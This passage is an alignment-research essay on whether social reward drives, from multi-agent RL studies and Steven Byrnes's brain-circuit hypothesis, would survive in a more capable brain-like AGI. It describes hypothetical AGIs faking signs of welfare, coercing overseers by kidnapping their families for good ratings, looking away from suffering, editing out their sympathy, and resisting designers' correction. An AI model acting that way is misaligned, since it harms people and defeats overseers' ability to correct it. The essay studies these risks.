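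Each learner had two neural networks. A large one chose the actions and learned during the learner's life. A much smaller one calculated an extra reward from either each player's recent rewards or their predicted future rewards, and the learner added this to the reward from its own apples. The small network changed only between generations, when slightly mutated copies of successful versions replaced unsuccessful ones.

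The slower timescale gave the learners time to adapt to a reward before selection acted on it. It also let Wang and colleagues select the two networks by different scores. When they grouped players at random and selected each by its own apples, cooperation did not evolve, because a player that gave up apples for the others lost to one that didn't. Cooperation did evolve when they grouped players that had recently cooperated to a similar degree. It also evolved when all five players in a group shared one reward network, selected by the group's total apples, while the networks that chose the actions were still selected by each player's own apples.

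This is the optimal reward problem with a social reward. The search resembles how evolution might have shaped human social drives, if groups with kinder members did better. But all the learners had the same design, so the search could not distinguish a reward for helping others from one that made up for a limit of the learners, such as slow learning about when the apples would run out.

### Recent simulations of social rewards

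These searches and simulations, and five more recent studies, change the reward, the partners, the payoffs or the information, but keep the learning method the same or nearly the same. None of them keeps a social reward fixed while making the learners more capable.

In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) base the reward on kinship. Each agent has a string of genes, and its reward is its own payoff plus h times its partner's payoff, where h is the share of genes the two have in common. With 64 agents, one for each possible string of six two-valued genes, Q-learners came to help a partner when h was larger than c/b, where c is the payoff the helper gives up and b is the payoff the partner gains. This is Hamilton's rule, the biologists' condition for when helping relatives spreads. Without the kinship term, all the agents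 defected.

These agents could tell their partners apart. In a second experiment they could not, so each had to treat everyone alike. The agents belonged to eight communities, with the same genes within a community, and had nine neighbors on average, most of them from their own community if few links led outside. A calculation from the paper's formulas shows that the best reward-seeking behavior then depends on whether an agent can recognize its neighbors. If a link to an outsider is a tenth as likely as a link within the community, an agent has on average five neighbors with identical genes and four outsiders with an average h of 3/7. The average h over all nine is 0.75, so an agent that cannot tell them apart should help everyone if b is at least 1.34 times c. If b is 1.4 times c, an agent that learned to recognize its neighbors would help only the five with the same genes, because the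 most similar outsiders have an h of 2/3 and helping them would be worthwhile only if b were above 1.5 times c. The reward would stay the same, but the four outsiders would lose all the help they had received.

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, took the size of a social reward from human data. Forty people chose between a safe payment and a risky lottery for themselves and a partner, and rated their happiness as they played. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a partner's loss lowered people's happiness when they had made the choice themselves than when the partner had. They used the result, 1.118, as the weight of a guilt penalty for two simulated learners playing a similar lottery. The learners chose the safe option in 46 per cent of rounds, close to the human players' 48 per cent. They chose it in 10 per cent with no penalty, 15 per cent with a weight of 0.5,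 and 40 per cent with a weight of 1.

The close match is weak evidence that the human estimate is right. The estimate's standard error is 7.39, more than six times the estimate itself, so a weight of zero or even a negative weight would fit the data about as well. Mehta and Shah acknowledge this and treat the number as a starting guess. They also trained each version with a single random seed and matched behavior for only one small network with fixed training settings. They did not test other learners, which might choose the safe option more or less often under the same penalty.

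Most social rewards assume that a learner can read the other agents' rewards directly, which no person can. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed that assumption. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what happens to it, then applies the prediction to what it sees happen to the others, to estimate the reward it would have received in their place. The estimates are then used in standard social rewards, including one that increases when the others do well on average and one that penalizes the agent for being ahead of or behind the others.

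In Cleanup and in a game where some agents have to pull a lever, at a loss to themselves, so that others can escape, the best version of the method matched agents that saw the true rewards. In Cleanup, agents that disliked inequality produced more with estimated rewards than with the true ones, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In Harvest, agents with the true rewards collected more in total, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent.

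In this design, the reward makes the agent care about others, and its estimate of what they enjoy determines what that concern responds to. Either can fail separately. Mohamed and colleagues note that an agent that only cleans the river may stop seeing apples and lose its ability to recognize how much others enjoy them, so they make each agent keep learning from stored examples of its own rewards. If agents have different tastes, the estimate still reflects what the observer would like, however accurate its model of itself becomes. A more capable learner would therefore guess better about others who resemble it, but it would need another source of information to treat those who don't well.

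Mohamed and colleagues also restricted how much of the world each agent could see. The version that uses the estimates to weight what the agent learns from each action still led to cooperation. This experiment tested a social reward on weaker learners, but a designer who plans to improve the learner needs to know how the reward affects stronger ones.

Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, placed agents in a social network and gave them a share of their neighbors' rewards. Some agents cared about all their direct neighbors, and others only about neighbors with whom they formed a closed triangle or who linked them to the best-connected agent. These preferences changed how often agents fired at each other in the game Harvest and how much they cleaned in the game Cleanup. The same amount of concern for others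 therefore produces different behavior depending on whom the agents care about.

A fixed amount of social reward can also become wrong when the payoffs change. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that reward or penalize one another. In its prisoner's dilemma, both players lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and a player who cooperates alone loses 3 while the other loses nothing. In one earlier method, agents exchange tokens of a fixed size, which must be worth at least 1 in this game to make cooperation the better choice. If all the payoffs become ten times larger, the dilemma is the same but the token must be worth at least 10. Another method, in which agents learn how much to reward each other, achieved cooperation at the original scale but not after rescaling.

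Altmann and colleagues' own method does not fix the size of the reward adjustment. An agent that has just done better than expected reports its reward to its neighbors, who reply with the difference between that reward and their own recent average. Both then adjust their rewards by these differences, so a player who exploits another receives a penalty that grows with the stakes.

They changed the payoffs but not the learners. A more capable learner could upset the balance in the same way, under the same rules, by finding a selfish strategy that earns ten times as much as any the weaker learner knew. A social reward large enough to outweigh every temptation the weaker learner could find would then be too small.

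## Whether human social drives would keep working in a brain-like AGI

A programmer can write the social rewards in these simulations in a few lines. Nobody can yet do the same for a human social drive, because we don't know exactly how the brain computes one. Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part, has worked for years on a hypothesis about how it does, which he hopes will help programmers build a brain-like AGI that cares about people. His *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) argues that the hypothesis still needs much more work, especially experimental data on how neurons connect, and that AI researchers have no good solution either.

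### How a fixed circuit could reward a thought about someone else

Suppose a man's acquaintance Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. The remark hurts, and Byrnes traces the hurt to a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem. That circuit cannot understand the remark. Its meaning exists only as activity in some set of neurons in the cortex, which learned all its concepts from scratch, so the genome could not have wired those particular neurons to the circuit in advance. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. He first sketched a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), and in simplified form it has four steps:

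1. The brainstem contains simple detectors for faces, human voices and certain kinds of touch, which work from birth.
2. Whenever these detectors fire, they train a predictor in the learning part of the brain to recognise the brain activity that goes with meeting a person. When nobody is there, the training pauses but the predictor keeps running, so it also responds when the learner merely thinks about a person.
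3. Other predictors learn what usually comes before the learner's own feelings. One learns that a punch in the stomach goes with a cringe. The thought of somebody else taking the punch activates some of the same neurons, so for a moment this predictor responds weakly.
4. The steering circuit now has two signals it can use. One indicates that the learner is thinking about a person, and the other is a brief echo of a feeling. The circuit treats the feeling as the other person's and sends out a reward or a punishment.

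Byrnes illustrates pausing with geese, though he has not studied the research on them in depth. Goslings become attached to a salient object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching, usually their mother but sometimes a boot or a box. He suggests that a crude detector trains a "mother" predictor during those hours, and that the training then stops for good.

The reward also has to respond to the learner's beliefs about things it cannot see. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses spiders to explain why. The genome can build a detector for spiders in view, but not for spiders that a person only believes to be nearby. If the brain relied only on its learned expectations, a hidden spider would seem bad at first, but no punishment would follow, and the person would learn that closing their eyes solves the problem. A predictor placed before the reward prevents this, because the belief itself then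 triggers a real punishment. Similarly, the thought of an absent friend in trouble is unpleasant each time, and most people never learn to stop minding.

Two more quantities shape the response. One is a setting that marks the other person as a friend or an enemy. The other is bodily arousal, such as a jump in heart rate, which rises with how much seems to be at stake in dealing with that person. Leaving out most of the detail, Byrnes's description amounts to this:

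    reward = person × friend × arousal × feeling

Here "person" runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the learner is thinking of someone as a person. "Friend" runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and "feeling" is the pleasure or distress that the learner attributes to them. Byrnes suspects that two groups of cells that suppress each other set the friend value, as two known groups do for hunger and fullness, but nobody has found them. What the learner experiences also depends on whether the other person is thinking about the learner:

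| | Other person is thinking of something else | Other person is thinking about the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: their happiness is pleasant and their suffering unpleasant | Approval: being liked is pleasant and being disliked unpleasant |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: their suffering is pleasant | Provocation: picking a fight is pleasant |

Most rewards in machine learning depend only on what an outside observer could see. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls these rewards behaviorist and argues that they lead a capable learner to deceive people, since a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Human social drives also respond to thoughts. Byrnes says he would never destroy a planet of peaceful aliens to get his spouse a bubble tea, even if nobody could find out, because he would know about the aliens and the thought of destroying them would hurt.

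### What a social-instinct AGI would inherit

Byrnes uses the term "social-instinct AGI" for a brain-like AGI whose reward function includes drives modeled on these circuits. Its designers would choose the drives and the experience from which its goals develop, but not the goals themselves. Experience alone would not be enough to produce human social behavior, just as a wolf or a chimpanzee raised in a loving human family does not grow up to act like a human. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he makes the same point with MuZero, a program that learns to play games by planning. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never develop a goal such as fighting for justice.

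Designers could leave out some human drives. Byrnes would like to leave out spite, for instance by fixing the friend setting at a positive value, and he argues that an AGI with sympathy for the victims of bullies would not need spite to stand up to the bullies. But the learner reads other people's feelings through echoes of its own, so one that has never felt spite might misread it in others. He now thinks designers may have to include a little, perhaps only during training. He also thinks the sense of fairness may grow out of the same reactions as jealousy, in which case removing one would remove both.

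The machine would also probably not grow up with a human body in a human community, and it would have only the parts of the circuitry that researchers had worked out. It could have ten times as many artificial neurons as would fit in a brain. Byrnes thinks it could plausibly also run a thousand times faster than a brain, in which case a week of computing would give it about twenty years of experience.

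These differences weaken the simplest argument for safety, that people with these drives are mostly decent and so the machine would be too. Byrnes accepts that argument only for a machine within the human range in every respect. For any other machine, designers would need a theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral intuitions, and nobody has one. He sees no obvious link between intelligence and kindness in people, and even if there were one, he would hesitate to extrapolate it far beyond the human range. Even so, he is more optimistic about copying social drives than about building in a chosen goal, because human beings show that the drives can work. In *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien* (2025), he says he is not offering an AGI with an approval drive as a sure solution.

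### Why the drives might fail

In Byrnes's explanation, the human approval drive is a compensating reward. A perfect planner that wanted allies would try to please people only when this helped. Real people, especially children, often fail to think of such a plan or can't be bothered to carry it out. Someone who enjoys being liked gains more allies, but also seeks approval where it is useless. Byrnes says he does not expect this reasoning to apply to AGIs.

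An AGI would therefore not need the drive to win allies, but would still have it if the designers put it there. Whether people would benefit depends on how the machine earned the reward. Byrnes lists five ways a person can fail to feel sympathy for someone who is suffering, and each changes one factor in the formula. The person can avoid thinking about the sufferer or think of them as a kind of automaton, either of which brings "person" close to zero. Seeing them as an enemy turns "friend" negative, seeing them as unimportant lowers "arousal", and believing that they are doing well gives "feeling" the wrong value.

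Sympathy gives people a motive for all five, because other people's suffering is unpleasant to them and each of the five stops that unpleasant feeling. Byrnes finds it more surprising that people ever keep looking than that they look away. A more capable learner would have more ways to look away. It could leave its dealings with people to another program and read only cheerful summaries, or it could convince itself with an argument that people are better off than they say.

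A brain-like AGI could also produce the cues that its social drives reward without improving anyone's welfare. Byrnes gives the example of an AGI that kidnaps its overseers' families to force them to give it good ratings. He argues that no clear line separates meeting a goal in an ingenious way from exploiting a loophole in it, so a learner that can do one can do the other. Sympathy is risky even if the learner doesn't fake any cues. Byrnes points out that sympathy alone favors slipping antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks against their wishes. In people, the desire for approval usually outweighs sympathy in such cases, but this has never been tested in a learner able to medicate a whole city.

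People also live in conditions that an AGI would not share. They depend on others for years as children and to some extent all their lives, others can catch them misbehaving, and few have much more power than those around them. The circuit's settings respond to all these conditions. Arousal depends on how much is at stake, and a machine that needs nothing from people has little at stake with them. According to Byrnes, a learner comes to see someone who makes its life worse less as a friend and more as an enemy, though he has not worked out how this happens. The people who monitor an AGI, refuse its requests and retrain it would be making its life worse.

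The approval drive also responds only to those whom the learner likes and admires. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, and that powerful people surround themselves with flatterers because it feels nice. An AGI might come to admire other AGIs and care as little about human opinion as people do about the opinion of birds. He does think the drive makes people a little reluctant to break norms in secret, because the situation always somewhat resembles earlier ones in which they got caught. But he is confident of this only in the short run, and an AGI that had never been caught would have no such memories.

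As the learner improves, its drives could become less connected to real people. The "person" predictor takes its input from the learner's concepts, which may change a great deal along the way. Discussing the goslings, Byrnes doubts that a brain could keep such a predictor accurate after its training had stopped, because there would be nothing independent to check it against. A predictor trained on its own confident outputs might slowly come to respond to noise. In people, regular contact with others keeps correcting the predictor, but an AGI could go for long periods without such contact.

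Finally, people cannot rewrite their brainstems, but a learner able to edit its own code could set the weight on sympathy to zero. Its owners might make that change even if the learner did not want to. Byrnes expects competition to create pressure to replace generous social-instinct AGIs with selfish ones.

### Why they might last

The thirst penalty in the foraging experiments compensated for slow learning by helping the learner discover a means to food. Sympathy, by contrast, rewards other people's well-being, which is close to what the designers want for its own sake. Someone who wants others to be happy will do more for them after learning to understand them better and plan further ahead.

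This already happens as children grow up. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat a video game and beams when the adult watches, even though the adult has repeatedly said he does not care. The boy assumes that others enjoy what he enjoys. Byrnes thinks that children gradually do this less between the ages of four and sixteen, and respond more to what the other person actually likes. On his account, the drive stays the same while the child's model of other people improves.

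Childhood is a much larger upgrade than any in the experiments so far. A newborn's cortex has learned almost nothing, while an adult can plan decades ahead, remembers thousands of people and may run a company. Yet the same kind of circuit supplies the rewards the whole time. Byrnes argues that desires keep adjusting to the reward throughout life and fade if it stops supporting them, so on his view adult kindness is not just a habit left over from childhood. Learned concern may fade slowly, however. In an experiment reported by the University of Southern California's Dornsife College, researchers linked another person's joy to rewards for the participants, who came to care about that person and went on caring after the rewards ended.

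A learner may also defend the values it has. In a brain-like AGI, as Byrnes describes it, the learner accepts or rejects a plan based on its current estimate of the plan's value, before any reward arrives. Many people avoid addictive drugs, even though taking them would be highly rewarding, because they do not want to become addicts. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and so change their own reward to match their values. By the same logic, an AGI that cared about people would reject a plan to delete its sympathy, because it could foresee that people would be worse off.

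The approval drive strengthens this argument. Byrnes thinks that people's self-image leans heavily towards what their friends and idols admire, and that this self-image governs what they would change about themselves if they could. An AGI that admired kind people might edit itself to become kinder.

### Helping or looking away

Both sides agree that a better learner would get more reward from its drives, but they disagree about whether it would do so by helping people or by avoiding the discomfort of their suffering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a friend's suffering gives the learner a reward of −10 until it either helps or looks away. Helping ends the suffering but takes effort worth −4. Looking away takes effort worth only −1, but it ends the learner's discomfort without ending the friend's suffering. An approval drive would add 2 for pride if the learner helps and −3 for shame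 if it looks away.

| Learner | Helping | Looking away |
|---|---|---|
| Human ability, sympathy only | −4 | −1 |
| Human ability, sympathy and approval | −2 | −4 |
| Ten times better at helping | +1.6 | −4 |
| Ten times better at looking away, and able to do it without shame | −2 | −0.1 |
| Better at both | +1.6 | −0.1 |
| Better at both, but indifferent to approval | −0.4 | −0.1 |

With sympathy alone, the learner looks away at every level of ability shown. With approval as well, the outcome depends on which skill improves faster. This fits Byrnes's view that approval is one reason people attend to suffering, along with love, anxiety and a general interest in others. Strong sympathy is therefore not enough to make a learner kind. Byrnes compares the choice between helping and looking away to finding litter in a park, where people may pick up a single piece but walk away from a heap. If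 helping takes time, a stronger drive makes that time more painful, so strengthening an AGI's compassion beyond the human range could make it more likely to look away.

Defenders of persistence can reasonably reply that the table counts only the reward the learner will feel. A learner that judges plans by what it has come to want would also count the friend's continued suffering, at −10, so looking away would score −10.1 and the learner would always help. People do sometimes judge plans this way, as the disulfiram example shows. But a learner protects its values only against plans that it recognises as threats to them. People often look away, and when they do, they usually think of something else they had to do, not "I will ignore my friend while she suffers".

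Designers could block some of the escape routes. Fixing the friend setting at a positive value would stop the learner from turning people into enemies, and setting a minimum for arousal would stop it from treating anyone as wholly unimportant. The other three routes depend on what the learner pays attention to, what it sees as a person and how happy it believes people to be. These all belong to the learned part of the system, which is the part that improves.

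The comparison with childhood is also limited. Although adults are far more capable than infants, hardly any stop needing other people or become too powerful to punish. Byrnes's remark about flatterers concerns the few who come closest, and it suggests that their social drives still work but lead them to choose pleasant company over honest company. That is some evidence that these drives would fail in a brain-like AGI, though he offers it as an everyday observation, not a measurement.

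Protecting one's values also has a drawback, because it preserves whatever values the learner has at the time. If its sympathy has already drifted towards people who merely look happy, the learner will defend that drifted sympathy and may resist designers who try to correct it. Byrnes notes that people, by contrast, are usually content for their goals to change as they grow older, and he attributes this partly to the approval drive. That drive might make an AGI kinder, but it could also make it less kind if the people or machines it admired changed.

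Byrnes suggests that some sociopaths have unusually low arousal, which weakens sympathy and approval but leaves drives such as hunger at normal strength. If he is right, ordinary intelligence does not produce concern for others without the social drives, and setting one quantity wrong is enough to remove that concern. A machine without a heartbeat or stress hormones would need a substitute for arousal, and its designers would have to get it right.

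### Intelligence and cooperation in repeated games

Experiments on people can show how ability affects cooperation within the human range. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, divided participants into higher- and lower-scoring groups using a reasoning test. Within each group, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average.

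Groups of higher scorers and groups of lower scorers cooperated about equally at first. As they played more games, cooperation rose among the higher scorers and fell among the lower scorers. The difference disappeared when the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, so that games lasted two rounds on average. When people were grouped by personality instead, agreeableness, the trait closest to a social drive, raised cooperation at first, but the effect did not last.

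Cleverer people were better at keeping up cooperation where it benefited them, but no kinder where the benefit was small. This matches Bear and Rand's model, in which careful thinkers cooperate with partners who can return the favor. An AGI might therefore treat people well even without a social drive, if both sides have something to offer and can walk away. The experiment does not cover a player who can no longer lose anything by defecting, and the fading effect of agreeableness suggests that a kind disposition may not outweigh incentives. But the players were strangers, the stakes were small, and a personality questionnaire is only a rough measure of the drives that Byrnes describes.

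### What contraception shows

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, draws a pessimistic lesson from human evolution. Our ancestors could not reason about reproductive success, but inherited appetites for food and sex led them to reproduce anyway. Modern humans can reason about it, but instead of starting to pursue it, they kept the appetites and invented contraception. Soares expects that an AI system may likewise seem to share its designers' aims while it is weak, then stop serving them once its abilities extend to new situations.

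Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison. Evolution shaped human values only indirectly, by selecting genomes that specify reward circuits and a way of learning, and each person's values then formed during life. He thinks human abilities grew so suddenly because culture let people pass on what they had learned, which added far more learning than evolution could respond to. AI developers directly train the system that acts, so he sees no reason to expect the same break.

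Pope's objection is weaker against brain-like AGI than against other kinds of AI, because a brain-like AGI would have the structure he describes in humans. Its designers would still have an advantage over evolution, since they could watch it learn and could change its reward within its lifetime.

The example supports both sides, depending on what one takes the objective to be. Contraception broke the link between sex and children, which the reward never covered, but it did not weaken the sex drive. People still seek sex, food and company, and in that sense the inherited rewards have survived an enormous increase in human knowledge and power. Concern for strangers on another continent is a similar case. It does little for the reproductive success of those who feel it, so it looks like a malfunction from the standpoint of evolution, but a designer who wants a machine to care about people would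 welcome it.

A social drive would probably survive in a more capable learner, as long as the circuit that produces it stayed intact. People would benefit if the drive rewarded their actual welfare. If it rewarded only signs of welfare, such as smiles and praise, a capable learner could find ways to get the reward without improving anyone's welfare, much as people use contraception to have sex without reproducing. The human circuit starts from faces and voices, and responds to actual welfare only through the learner's beliefs about how others are doing. As the learner improves, those beliefs can become more accurate, or they can shift toward whatever brings more reward.

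### A test for a social drive

An experiment could measure which of these happens. The learner would live in a simulated town and have its own task, such as collecting food. The experimenters would compute each resident's welfare directly from their health, food and freedom to move around, which they could do only because they wrote the simulation. The learner would see only the residents' faces, speech and behavior, which usually but not always reflect welfare. Its social drive would follow the formula above. The experimenters would tune the drive once, on the weakest learner, to make the residents as well off as possible, and then freeze it.

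Starting from the weakest learner, they would then increase its memory, planning depth, lifespan and options. The new options matter most, so the experimenters should add them one by one. One might let the learner avoid the parts of town where people are suffering, and another might let it make residents smile without helping them. A third could let it do its own task without the residents, and a fourth could let it change the weight on its drive.

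Pan and colleagues found that performance could drop suddenly at a certain network size, so two levels of each ability would not be enough. With five levels of each, raising the abilities one at a time requires 17 versions of the learner, counting the weakest. Raising them all together adds four more. The experiment would test each version with three rewards: the frozen drive, no social drive, and a drive newly tuned for that version. With 20 runs of each combination, it would take 1,260 runs, plus the searches for the new drives.

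The version without a social drive would show how much good behavior comes from a lack of skill, like the poor aim that kept the peace in Gathering. The freshly tuned drive would show how much the residents lose because the designer kept the old one. In every run, the experimenters would record the reward from the drive separately from the residents' welfare:

| Reward from the drive | Residents' welfare | Likely explanation |
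|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The learner serves the drive by helping |
| Rises | Falls | The learner produces the signs of welfare without the welfare |
| Moves from negative towards zero | Falls | The learner avoids the residents or no longer treats them as people |
| Any change | Same as without the drive | The drive has no effect at this level of ability |

The experimenters could check these explanations by reading the factors of the formula during each run. If the "person" signal fell while residents were suffering nearby, the learner would be avoiding them. If the signal stayed high but the learner judged the residents to be much happier than they were, it would be deceiving itself or manipulating the signs of their feelings.

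Raising the abilities together matters because some failures occur only when a learner has several of them. A learner that can avoid the poor part of town but plans only one step ahead will walk into it by accident and help whoever it meets. One that plans further and remembers where the suffering is can choose a route on which it never sees any.
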